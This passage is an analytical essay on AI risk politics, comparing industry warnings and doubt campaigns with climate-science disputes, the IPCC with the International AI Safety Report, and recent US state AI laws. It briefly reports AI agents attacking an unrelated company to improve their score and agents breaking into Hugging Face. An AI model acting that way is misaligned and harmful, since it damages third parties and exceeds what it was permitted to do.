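The companies' record on regulation gives the critics better evidence. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* says the companies spent 2023 insisting they were worried about safety and "pro-regulation", and calls their promises fickle. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Companies also had many chances to shape the agenda. In 2023 they had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society groups did, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 forum post by a supporter of stricter rules. That figure doesn't show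 what the companies said in the meetings, though, and they may have used them to argue against regulation.

SB 1047 counts against the theory that companies frightened legislators to obtain rules that would crush small competitors. The bill's $100 million threshold would have burdened the richest developers and spared most start-ups, but Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it. Their behaviour fits better with wanting credit for concern while avoiding binding obligations.

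One problem with the theory that fear attracts investors is that companies can raise money without predicting disaster. Nvidia and Meta raised and spent enormous sums while their leaders dismissed the danger. Fear can also hurt a company's business, as it did when Trump's government blocked two of Anthropic's models.

A warning is better evidence of sincerity when the person or company giving it makes a sacrifice. Hinton gave up his job at Google, and Coxon gave up Anthropic shares. Anthropic let outside evaluators into its offices, and OpenAI said it would slow work on a model because of cybersecurity concerns. This evidence is stronger for the two individuals than for the companies, which gave up less relative to their size and could hope for a better reputation in return.

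Many people also gave the warning when they had nothing to sell. Turing, Wiener and Good did so before there was an AI industry. In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote the sentence about superhuman machines threatening humanity's existence that Senator Blumenthal later quoted to him. That was ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, so he can't have written it to advertise ChatGPT. It may have helped him recruit staff and donors for OpenAI later that year, but starting a company because of a fear doesn't make the fear insincere.

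If companies tried to frighten the public, they had little success. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post about how to communicate AI risk, cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries. In that survey, concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, even though people were hearing more about extinction. Companies may still have tried, and a company seeking influence would care more about a few officials and investors than about the public.

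Well-funded campaigners have a reason to keep worry about AI risk alive, just as companies have a reason to manage it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique of one of the main arguments for AI risk, notes that the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million to work on existential risk. The paper's main objection is that such a high level of concern needs an equally strong argument. That is a better challenge than suspicion about motives, because whether someone is paid to make an argument doesn't affect how strong it is.

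Sincere fear can be distinguished from strategy when the two lead to different behaviour. A company that believes its warnings is more likely to support rules that hurt it more than its rivals, and to keep warning when the government is hostile and customers are nervous. A company that uses fear as a tactic is more likely to stop its warnings when they start to hurt it. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 looks more like sincere fear, and OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 looks more like strategy, although OpenAI could have disliked that bill for the reasons it gave.

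Private records would be more decisive. The critics would be right about the executives who signed the extinction statement if those executives were telling one another at the time that the danger was nonsense, and wrong if they sounded more frightened in private than in public. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could bring some of those records into court, but the case concerns what the company did in 2026 and may never reach its messages from 2023.

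## What do the fights over climate science teach about AI risk?

Private records eventually settled a similar argument about the tobacco industry. In 1969 an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product", and lawsuits later forced the industry to release millions of pages of internal documents. Manufactured doubt is a deliberate effort to delay action by making a finding look less certain than it is. Opponents of climate policy later used the same tactic, and people on both sides of the AI debate now cite that precedent. Some people who fear AI compare sceptics of the risk to the oil lobby, while some sceptics think the AI companies' warnings are the real corporate misdirection.

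### Organised doubt

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced the tactic of casting doubt on scientific findings from tobacco to acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming, and found some of the same people in each dispute. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, helped the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds distribute millions of dollars for medical research and later attacked climate science. Oreskes and Conway thought he and his allies, several of whom had worked on Cold War weapons, were driven less by money than by a belief that environmental rules led towards socialism. The group only had to keep the question looking open, without proving that the climate was stable, and reporters helped them by giving both sides equal space.

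Some of the book's critics accept climate science. Oreskes had accused William Nierenberg, who chaired a 1983 National Academy report on carbon dioxide, of using the report to play down the danger. His son Nicolas and two co-authors studied the report's records and concluded that it reflected what the committee thought at the time. Nicolas was not neutral, but other historians can check the archive. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann accepted most of the book's facts but thought it wrongly assumed that governments act once people understand the science. Emissions also rose in many countries where organised sceptics were weak. The evidence that a campaign existed is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how much delay it caused.

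### How the American parties separated after Kyoto

In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. That December, President Clinton's negotiators agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, which set no limits for developing countries. Around that time, roughly half of Republicans and half of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about four in ten Republicans.

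The psychologist Jon Krosnick and his colleagues polled Americans before and after Clinton's public campaign for the treaty in the autumn of 1997. Average opinion hardly changed, but the gap between the parties widened, which was the most important result.

One explanation is that conservative think tanks persuaded Republicans to doubt the science. The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap documented how these groups promoted a handful of sceptical scientists to Congress and the press. The pollsters Moynihan, Langer and Craighill (2010) cite that work in discussing how opponents "effectively challenged definitions of global warming as a significant problem".

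The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula offered a less familiar explanation in 2021. They analysed decades of news coverage and found that it carried more messages about climate change from Democratic politicians than from Republican politicians or organised sceptics. Republican voters tended to become more sceptical after the Democratic messages, apparently in reaction against a party they disliked. The timing alone doesn't prove that the messages caused the scepticism, since Democrats may speak up most when a fight has already started. But if the explanation is right, politicians who warn about a risk can make the other party's voters less worried about it.

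### What the leaked emails changed

In November 2009, shortly before a climate summit in Copenhagen, someone broke into a server at the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit in Britain and posted more than a thousand emails and other documents online. Critics called the affair "Climategate". In the most quoted email, the unit's director, Phil Jones, described using a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in temperatures estimated from some tree rings, not in the world's actual temperature. Those estimates stop matching thermometer readings after about 1960, and Jones had replaced the misleading part on a graph with thermometer readings.

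Several inquiries followed. The largest, led by the retired civil servant Muir Russell, found no evidence of dishonesty or corruption in the emails (Satter, 2010, *'Climategate' inquiry mostly vindicates scientists*). It said that a subject of such global importance demands the highest standards of honesty, rigour and openness (Physics Today, 2010, *Climategate review clears scientists of dishonesty*). Russell thought the scientists and their university had failed on openness, because they had been unhelpful and defensive when people asked for data. He also called Jones's graph misleading, because its caption did not explain what Jones had done.

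Sceptics were not satisfied with the British inquiries. Montford argued in *Climategate Inquiries* that they were hurried, had unclear terms and took too little care over independence. For example, the Royal Society let the unit under investigation suggest which papers one panel should look at. That is a fair complaint about the procedure, but the better evidence about the science came from people who did not rely on the unit. Richard Muller, a physicist who had been scathing about the emails, assembled his own team to reanalyse the world's temperature records, and in 2011 it found much the same warming.

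The leak's effect on the public looks large at first. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) compared a survey of 2,164 Americans in autumn 2008 with one of 1,001 around New Year 2010, about six weeks after the leak. Between the two surveys, the share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71 to 57 percent, and the share who trusted scientists as a source of information about it fell by 9 points, to 74 percent.

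But most of the fall in belief happened before the leak. Pew Research Center's *Fewer Americans See Solid Evidence of Global Warming* reports a survey that ended on 4 October 2009, more than six weeks before the emails came out. The survey used a different question but also found a drop, with the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of warming falling from 71 percent in April 2008 to 57 percent. Among independents, it fell from 75 to 53 percent.

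Leiserowitz and colleagues also asked people about the emails. Only 29 percent had heard of the story, and about a quarter of Americans had followed it at all. Of those who had followed it, 47 percent said it had made them more certain that warming was not happening, which comes to about 12 percent of the public. In the same group, 80 percent of conservatives and 9 percent of liberals said the story had made them trust scientists less. The emails seem mainly to have given people who already distrusted climate science another reason to do so.

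Belief in global warming recovered to 61 percent by June 2010, according to Inside Climate News' *Multiple Polls Reveal Overwhelming Concern about Global Warming among Americans*, and to 64 percent by May 2011. Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists* reports that 72 percent of Americans trusted environmental scientists at least moderately in 2006 and 74 percent did in 2020. The Week's *What impact did 'Climategate' have on public opinion?* describes a study of internet searches that found neither the Climategate emails nor a later error about glaciers had a lasting effect on public interest.

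The leak may have done more damage among people with influence. Maibach (2011) reported that it undermined belief in global warming among American television weather presenters, whom much of the public trusts on the subject. Senator James Inhofe called for criminal investigations of 17 climate scientists, and Jones, who received death threats, said he had considered suicide. A climate bill passed by the House of Representatives in June 2009 had stalled in the Senate by the end of the year, although senators were also fighting over health care and worrying about the economy.

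### The recession as a rival explanation

American unemployment rose from 6.6 percent in October 2008 to about 10 percent at the end of 2009. Psychologists have suggested that people have a "finite pool of worry", so those who fear losing their jobs worry less about climate change. In *Business cycle effects on concern about climate change* (2011), the economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found that when a state's unemployment rate rose, its residents searched Google less often for "global warming". The political scientist Lyle Scruggs reached a similar conclusion in a study covered by UConn Today's *Climate Change Skepticism Stems from Recession, UConn Study Finds*.

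States with high unemployment may differ from other states in many ways, which weakens these comparisons. Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed the same 1,043 people in 2008 and 2011. People whose own finances or local economy had suffered were no more likely than others to stop believing in climate change. Changes in political cues explained the decline better. John McCain, the Republican candidate for president in 2008, supported a limit on emissions, but within two years few leading Republicans did. During a later downturn, E&E News' *Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?* reported that Leiserowitz expected climate attitudes to hold steady even as voters turned their attention to the economy.

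The later study *Do opinions regarding climate change adjust to economic conditions?* (2021) suggests why the results conflict. In a large panel survey, economic conditions meaningfully affected opinions about climate change only among people in the labour force. Retired people and others outside it had less to lose, so a study of everybody could easily miss the effect.

In 2012, Robert Brulle and his colleagues published the broadest comparison of causes. They combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a quarterly index of American concern about climate change, and tested it against the weather, scientific publications, news coverage, campaigning, the economy and the behaviour of politicians. The economy and politicians' statements and votes mattered most. News coverage mattered too, but it largely reflected what politicians were doing. Extreme weather had no measurable effect on overall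 concern, and scientific publications had very little. Nine years is a short period for separating so many causes, but the panel study also found that cues were important.

### An error about glaciers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. In 2007 one of its reports called the chance that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 "very high" if warming continued at the current rate. The claim came from a report by the environmental group WWF and was based on news reports rather than peer-reviewed research, according to MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010).

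Some reviewers had noticed problems. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), an independent review by the world's science academies, examined the comments on the drafts. None of the six experts who read the section in the first draft criticised it. On the second draft, one reviewer pointed out that one sentence had the glaciers vanishing by 2035 and the next had them shrinking to 100,000 square kilometres by then. The section's authors did not fix this, and noted "Missed to clarify this one". Another reviewer, Hayley Fowler, cited research suggesting that some large glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing, and the authors replied that they had been unable to get the papers. India's government also called the conclusion "very drastic" and wanted it either referenced or deleted.

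When an Indian government report questioned how fast the glaciers were melting, the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". On 20 January 2010, the IPCC (2010) admitted that the estimates were "poorly substantiated" and that its authors had not applied its standards properly, but it stood by its general conclusion about shrinking glaciers. The mistake was in one paragraph of a 938-page volume. A Dutch government agency checked the IPCC volume for other errors and found the main conclusions unaffected.

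The InterAcademy Council called the IPCC process successful overall, but found problems beyond the glacier paragraph. Some authors had expressed "high confidence" in statements that had little evidence or were too vague to refute. The IPCC had also responded slowly to reports of errors, and its leaders had made statements that sounded like support for particular policies. The council recommended a stronger role for the editors who check that authors answer criticism, and a plan for replying quickly and thoughtfully when something goes wrong.

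### Telling people that scientists agree

Many campaigners concluded that doubt about the science was the problem, and that the remedy was to tell people how far scientists agree. In an experiment on about 1,100 Americans, published in 2015, Sander van der Linden and his colleagues told some participants that 97 percent of climate scientists had concluded that people were changing the climate. Those participants raised their estimates of scientific agreement by about 13 points on average, but their own belief in climate change, their worry and their support for action rose by much less. Van der Linden called agreement a "gateway belief", meaning that learning of it makes people more concerned, and their concern then leads them to support action.

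Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, reanalysed the data and called the gateway an illusion. He found no significant difference in support for action between people who had seen the message and those who had not. He also argued that campaigners had publicised the consensus for years without narrowing the party gap. In his own research, Americans who were best at science and arithmetic were the most divided about climate change, because they were better at defending their group's beliefs.

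Later evidence partly supports both. In a 2024 experiment with more than 10,000 people in 27 countries, such messages corrected people's idea of what scientists think and slightly increased belief and worry, but did not increase support for public action.

### Do scientists under attack understate?

Keynyn Brysse, Oreskes and two colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". One of their examples is the IPCC's 2007 projection of sea-level rise, which left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because researchers could not yet model them well. Brysse and her colleagues attributed this caution mainly to scientific norms of restraint, and thought accusations of alarmism probably reinforced it.

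In 2015 Stephan Lewandowsky and his colleagues, again including Oreskes, went further and described a "seepage" of sceptics' arguments into scientists' own work. Their main example was the "pause" in warming after 1998. Sceptics popularised the term, and climate scientists then adopted it in dozens of papers, although the long-term warming had not stopped. This seepage is harder to prove, because researchers have good reasons to study why temperatures rise faster in some decades than in others, and would probably have done so without any pressure.

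The glacier claim shows that the bias can also run towards overstatement. The InterAcademy Council also noted a Dutch finding that one of the IPCC's summaries emphasised the negative effects of climate change more than the report it summarised did. In the same report, scientists can understate what they find hard to model and overstate a vivid local example.

### Which lessons carry over to AI?

The lesson about errors applies more strongly to AI risk. A false date for the glaciers hardly affected the case for climate change, which rests on other evidence, but dated forecasts are a larger part of the case for AI risk. If by September 2027 no swarm of AI agents has done anything like the damage Amodei described, critics will quote his essay for years, as they still quote Herbert Simon on chess. They could fairly count the error against his judgement, although one missed date would not show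 that AI is safe. The IPCC's experience suggests publishing reviewers' criticisms and admitting mistakes before opponents find them.

Party cues matter for AI too. The Senate's unanimous vote in 1997 did not stop the parties from dividing over climate change, so its 99-to-1 vote on state AI laws in 2025 is weak evidence that AI will stay out of party politics. Liberals and conservatives have already begun to diverge in polls about AI and extinction. If Merkley and Stecula are right, warnings from Democratic politicians alone could widen that gap, even if they were all accurate. Republican politicians such as Josh Hawley may therefore do more to keep the issue from becoming partisan by speaking about it than additional Democrats would.

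Industry money is a less straightforward parallel. AI companies and investors spend heavily on politics, as oil companies did, but most of the known money goes to candidates and arguments about regulation rather than to disputing research on AI's dangers. AI companies also disagree with one another about those dangers, so taking the industry's money doesn't show which side someone is on. The heads of several AI companies have said their product might end civilisation, which oil companies did not usually say about theirs, while others, such as Nvidia's, call the fear overblown.

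The advice to publicise a consensus does not apply to AI risk, because AI researchers have no comparable agreement about catastrophe. In surveys, their estimates of its likelihood range from zero to near certainty. Seitz was a solid-state physicist, and only people who did not know that could take him for an authority on climate. But Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger from AI is negligible, is an expert in the field who shared computing's highest prize with Hinton and Bengio for the same work. A campaigner could accurately say that most of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. It would be false to say that "scientists agree that AI threatens humanity", and sceptics could use that error to do far more damage than they did with the one about glaciers.

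Climate scientists also have a long record of measurements, so anyone can check a past projection against what happened. The record includes carbon dioxide in the air above Hawaii since 1958 and thermometer readings from much of the world going back to the 19th century. AI researchers have a few years of test results and some incidents, none of which shows what a much more capable system would do. Doubting that AI will escape human control differs from denying that the planet has warmed, because the doubter is rejecting a forecast rather than a measurement.

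For the same reason, nobody can yet say whether AI researchers understate the danger. Some surely keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, as Hendrycks suggested when he described the 2023 statement as a "coming-out". Others have an incentive to overstate it, because they work for organisations that exist to reduce the risk or have learned that frightening estimates get them on television. Brysse and her colleagues could compare predictions of sea-level rise with the measured rise, but there is no equivalent check for predictions of extinction. People who cite climate science to argue that AI experts must be understating the danger are therefore assuming what they need to show.

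A campaign of doubt about the climate had to last for decades to protect an industry, while an AI company might need to delay a rule by only a few months to release its next model. But claims about AI's abilities can also be tested within months. A sceptic who said in 2025 that no AI agent would attack an unrelated company to improve its score had been proved wrong by the following summer.

### The IPCC and the International AI Safety Report

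The International AI Safety Report, which governments requested at the Bletchley summit, is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which followed an interim version in May 2024. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and officials at Britain's AI Security Institute help run it.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
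|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Two UN bodies founded it in 1988 to assess climate change, its effects and possible responses | Governments at Bletchley requested it in 2023 to inform decisions about general-purpose AI |
| Authorship | More than a thousand volunteer scientists, whom governments and others nominate | An independent team of over 30 writers, with advice from more than 100 experts |
| Governments' role | 194 governments agree the scope and approve the summaries line by line | Over 30 countries and organisations nominate advisers, who give technical feedback only |
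| Pace | Six full assessments in 37 years | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 |

The most important difference is who approves the text. After scientists draft an IPCC summary for policymakers, government delegates negotiate its wording in sessions that last for days and often end with an all-night meeting. The InterAcademy Council heard more complaints about this stage than any other, and observed that the delegates with the most endurance can have the most influence. But governments that have agreed to every sentence can't easily disown the result. The scientists can also refuse changes that contradict the underlying report, and the council thought governments' competing interests might cancel one another out.

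Bengio's team had full discretion over the content of the AI report, so no government could delete a sentence about loss of control. Governments also did not have to accept what the team wrote, and according to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments supporting it. China is listed among the countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 edition, but the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, is not. American officials could therefore ignore the report without contradicting anything they had signed.

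Some researchers want AI to have something closer to the IPCC. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that a leading machine-learning conference organise the work, drawing on the IPCC's process. Its members know the technology, but many work for the companies whose products they would assess. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) saw the appeal of an IPCC for AI, but warned that the original had been open to pressure from governments that preferred low estimates of risk. They expected AI developers to apply similar pressure. The participants also wanted an independent body to which companies could report problems in confidence, and cited the system NASA runs for aviation, which exists because airlines were reluctant to give such information directly to their regulator.

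An IPCC for AI would also be slow. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The 2026 edition of their report was five months old when agents broke into Hugging Face. An assessment that took six years would probably describe systems no longer in use. Line-by-line approval might still be worthwhile for a few short statements, such as what counts as a serious incident, because governments could agree on them quickly and would then find them hard to deny.

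### Doubt as a political tool

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, asked in 2018 whether anyone would do to AI risk what the tobacco industry did to cancer research. In *October Newsletter*, he introduced two papers on the subject, both reprinted in *AI and the Singularity*. The first distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which aims at better understanding, from politicised scepticism, which has another aim, such as avoiding regulation. The same person can have both motives, and Baum took no position on whether the sceptics were right.

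He found little politicised scepticism about superintelligence at the time. Sceptics were not running advertising campaigns and mostly did not attack scholars who disagreed with them. But he saw hints of it among academics protecting their field's reputation after the AI winters and executives with a reason to make software look harmless.

Baum thought that a campaign of doubt, if one came, could be more effective than those over tobacco and climate:

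- The experts best placed to judge the danger are often the people building the technology. It would be as if the farm scientists who grow tobacco were the ones studying whether it causes cancer.
- Many AI researchers are sincerely sceptical, so a company could find persuasive allies without paying them.
- The uncertainty is hard to remove. The basic physics of warming is simple enough to demonstrate in a laboratory, but nobody has an equally simple theory of intelligence.
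- Some of the companies own the search engines and social networks through which people learn about the subject.

Baum also foresaw a different tactic, in which companies express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their concern for the environment. Critics said something similar about the executives who signed the 2023 statement, and OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 the next year gave those critics some support. There is no good evidence so far that AI companies have used the tobacco tactic of accepting a danger in private while paying people to dispute it in public. President Trump took the word "hoax" from the climate fight, but his use of it doesn't show that a company was involved.

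In his second paper, Baum argued that it is better to prevent misinformation from spreading, because it is hard to correct once people believe it. This is reasonable advice for false quotations and invented statistics, but it is risky for forecasts about superintelligence, because experts disagree about them and somebody would have to decide which ones count as misinformation.

Some people who fear AI already use the vocabulary of the climate fight. The headline on Futrelle's article in The Nation referred to "AI risk deniers". "Denier" suits someone who says that the Hugging Face break-in never happened, but calling LeCun or Dietterich one accuses them of bad faith for holding a view that many of their colleagues share. It could also make other researchers afraid to voice doubts, and surveys and open letters would then overstate agreement. The climate scientists who missed the glacier error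 ignored warnings from two reviewers and a government.

Bengio has handled critics better than some of his allies have. Dietterich, who criticized AI Impacts' survey, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton are senior advisers to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and Narayanan's colleague Sayash Kapoor is one of its writers. Narayanan and Kapoor are known for arguing that people should treat AI as a normal technology, and they could raise their objections before Bengio's team finished the text.

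## How can anyone plan when official concern may not last?

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI less than 15 months after Biden signed it, without needing anyone's vote. Three later state laws require less of companies, but he cannot revoke them. Anyone who expects official concern to fade again has to weigh how strong a measure is against how long it will probably last.

### Orders and laws

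| Measure | Dates | Main duties for the largest developers | Concern in Washington at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | Signed October 2023, revoked January 2025 | Report training plans and safety tests | High |
| California's SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Low |
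| New York's RAISE Act | Signed 19 December 2025, amended March 2026, in force from January 2027 | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents within 72 hours, register with a new state office | Low |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026, in force from January 2027 | Disclose safety practices, report incidents, hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 | Partly revived, mainly over hacking |

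The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its heaviest duties on developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Biden's order used the same threshold, which has now outlasted the order. These companies must explain how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The law does not give the state power to block a model's release.

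New York copied most of this. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also adds an office inside the state's financial regulator and makes developers pay for it. The governor signed the act days after Trump issued an order against state AI laws, according to the National Law Review. Illinois then went further by making developers hire an outside party to check their compliance, as *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports.

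None of the three states passed its law at a peak of federal concern. The 2023 peak led to an order, and by early December the alarm of September 2026 had led to a voluntary accord and a task force. Three laws are a small sample, though, and they are not independent, since each later state borrowed from the ones before it. California legislators may also have been worried when federal officials were not.

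State laws can have effects well beyond the state. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), and a company is unlikely to run separate safety processes for different states. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the three laws as already "essentially a national framework".

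### How long a weaker law needs to catch up

Suppose a strong executive order does 10 units of good a year and lasts 15 months, for a total of 10 × 1.25 = 12.5 units. A weaker law that does 4 units a year matches that total after 12.5 ÷ 4 = 3.125 years, and any good it does after that is a gain. The units are invented, but the calculation can help identify which threats to a law matter most.

| What happens to the law | Time it needs to match the order |
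|---|---|
| It survives and companies obey it | 3.1 years |
| It has a 10 percent chance of repeal each year | 3.6 years, on average |
| It has a 30 percent chance of repeal each year | 7.8 years, on average |
| It has a 32 percent chance of repeal each year, or more | Never, on average |
| Congress suspends it for three years, after two years in force, and puts nothing in its place | 6.1 years |
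| Congress replaces it after two years with a federal law worth 6 units a year | 2.75 years |
| Companies do half of what it requires | 6.25 years |

In the rows on repeal, the law is worth 4 units in its first year and, in each later year, 4 units multiplied by the chance that it is still in force. If the yearly chance of repeal is *p*, the expected total over all future years is 4 ÷ *p*, which is 12.5 or less when *p* is at least 32 percent. Only a very changeable state legislature would be that likely to repeal the law.

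The comparison is a little unfair to Biden, because nobody knew in October 2023 that his order would last only 15 months. If he or a like-minded successor had governed until January 2029, it would have yielded about 52 units. At even odds between the two outcomes, the expected yield was about 32 units, which the law would need eight years to match. An official can also pursue both, since an order can start work within weeks while a legislature debates something more permanent. The reporting duties in Biden's order disappeared because Congress never put them into a statute.

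### Pre-emption and weak enforcement

Federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, is a more realistic danger than repeal. California's law provides that it will not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Trump's order of December 2025 did not settle the matter. Congress can override a state's AI laws, but the privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports.

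In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that would override some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes what they offered in return. The federal testing center would get a firm legal basis and $100 million a year. It would license outside auditors to judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate, whereas auditors in Illinois check only whether the developer follows its own framework. States could still regulate how people use AI but not how companies develop it.

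Several safety groups opposed the draft. Their best argument was that states had passed laws on catastrophic risk and Congress had not, so pre-emption would end the only approach that had worked. The argument for accepting the draft was that federal institutions take years to build, and waiting for a better bill would delay them further. The sum above suggests that pre-emption is worth accepting if the federal replacement is stronger than the state laws and starts when they stop. If Congress suspends the state laws first and promises a replacement later, keeping that promise depends on concern lasting.

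Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is now possible. Trump can still veto such a standard.

Weak enforcement is harder to notice than repeal, because the law stays on the books. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company that bears the full duties and a much smaller share for the leading ones. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the amendments. In all three states, only the attorney general can bring a case over these duties, so an attorney general who loses interest can leave the law unenforced. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in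 Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls California's system "foundational but limited" and asks whether disclosure is an adequate answer to catastrophic risk.

A law can also survive in name only if it lacks funding. New York's office can charge the developers for its work, which makes it less vulnerable when legislators look for savings. California's law also provides for a public computing cluster, but that part takes effect only if the legislature funds it. An official who drafts a law when concern is high should expect its budget to come under pressure later.

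### Work for the quiet years

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. In between, he convened a group of experts to draft a policy framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The state Senate passed an early version of the new bill by 37 votes to 0. The experts don't deserve all the credit, because the new bill dropped the most contested duties. But legislators had a text that answered the governor's objections at a time when Washington had stopped asking for such legislation.

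Preparation also reduces the risk of bad law. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any description of bomb-making on the internet. That draft would have caught chemistry teachers. The version that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly helped a crime. Legislators are less likely to write such a broad law if someone has spent a calm year working out which innocent people it would affect.

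Having a draft ready does not guarantee that Congress will act when concern rises. Obernolte and Trahan had published a 269-page draft three months before the alarm of September 2026, but Congress still passed nothing that autumn. In Kingdon's terms, there was a problem and a proposal but no political opening. Democrats had been reluctant to give Republicans a victory before the midterms, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too.

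Trained staff are harder to assemble at short notice than a text is to draft, and federal officials were lucky to still have some in 2026. Diplomacy can also continue at the technical level. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet welcomed the technical work at the Paris summit's side events. They suggested splitting future summits into one track for the most advanced AI and another for its public benefits. As a precedent, they cited a 1955 conference in Geneva where scientists from rival states shared knowledge about civilian nuclear power and helped create a lasting forum for nuclear governance. Nuclear engineers had a common interest in safe reactors, and AI researchers have a similar one in models that obey instructions, although much of their best work is a trade secret.

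A grant probably makes the most difference when concern about AI risk is low. In the 1970s Donald Michie failed to hold a second meeting on AI's dangers, partly for lack of money. In 2005 James Martin made a gift to Oxford, part of which paid for the institute where Nick Bostrom later wrote *Superintelligence*. But this success was picked out in hindsight, and other donors no doubt paid for institutes that nobody remembers. Funders should also avoid being a project's only source of money, because a collapse like FTX's can then suddenly end good research.

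### What false alarms cost

When a researcher warns of a disaster that doesn't come, people may ignore the next warning. Most of the evidence on this "cry wolf" effect comes from weather warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms. Expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher.

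Other studies found that false alarms had a smaller effect. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that an earlier evacuation that proved unnecessary had little influence on whether people left the next time. Residents can follow a hurricane on television for days and judge the danger for themselves, whereas a tornado warning gives them minutes. AI risk resembles the tornado in this respect, since most people can't check a claim about superintelligence and have to decide whether to trust whoever makes it.

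In an experiment published in 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide each day whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change whether they followed the advice. Telling them the probability of frost did, and they also made better decisions.

A forecaster who gives a disaster a modest probability also loses little credibility if it doesn't happen, and still gains some if it does. Suppose a listener is undecided between a forecaster who gives a particular disaster a 10 percent chance this year and a sceptic who gives it 1 percent. If the year passes without the disaster, the listener's confidence in the forecaster should fall only from 50 to 48 percent, because both expected a quiet year. If the forecaster had said 90 percent, that confidence should fall to 9 percent.

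Warnings without dates can't be tested this way, so they can't be credited as correct either. The pause letter and the one-sentence statement of 2023 named no year for a catastrophe, so humanity's survival since then does not refute them. Critics who treat them as failed predictions confuse a request for precautions with a forecast. Researchers would make that confusion less likely if they published a few forecasts about smaller events alongside each request, each with a date, a probability and a rule for deciding whether it had come true. Amodei's forecast about the internet would be more useful if he and other company heads published a series like it and recorded which ones came true.

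Successful prevention can also look like a false alarm. Programmers spent years correcting software that stored years with two digits, and when little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people concluded that the fear had been silly. Some countries that had done much less also had few failures, so historians still argue about how much of the work was necessary. People who want credit for prevention need to record beforehand what they expect to happen without it, and preferably find a comparison.

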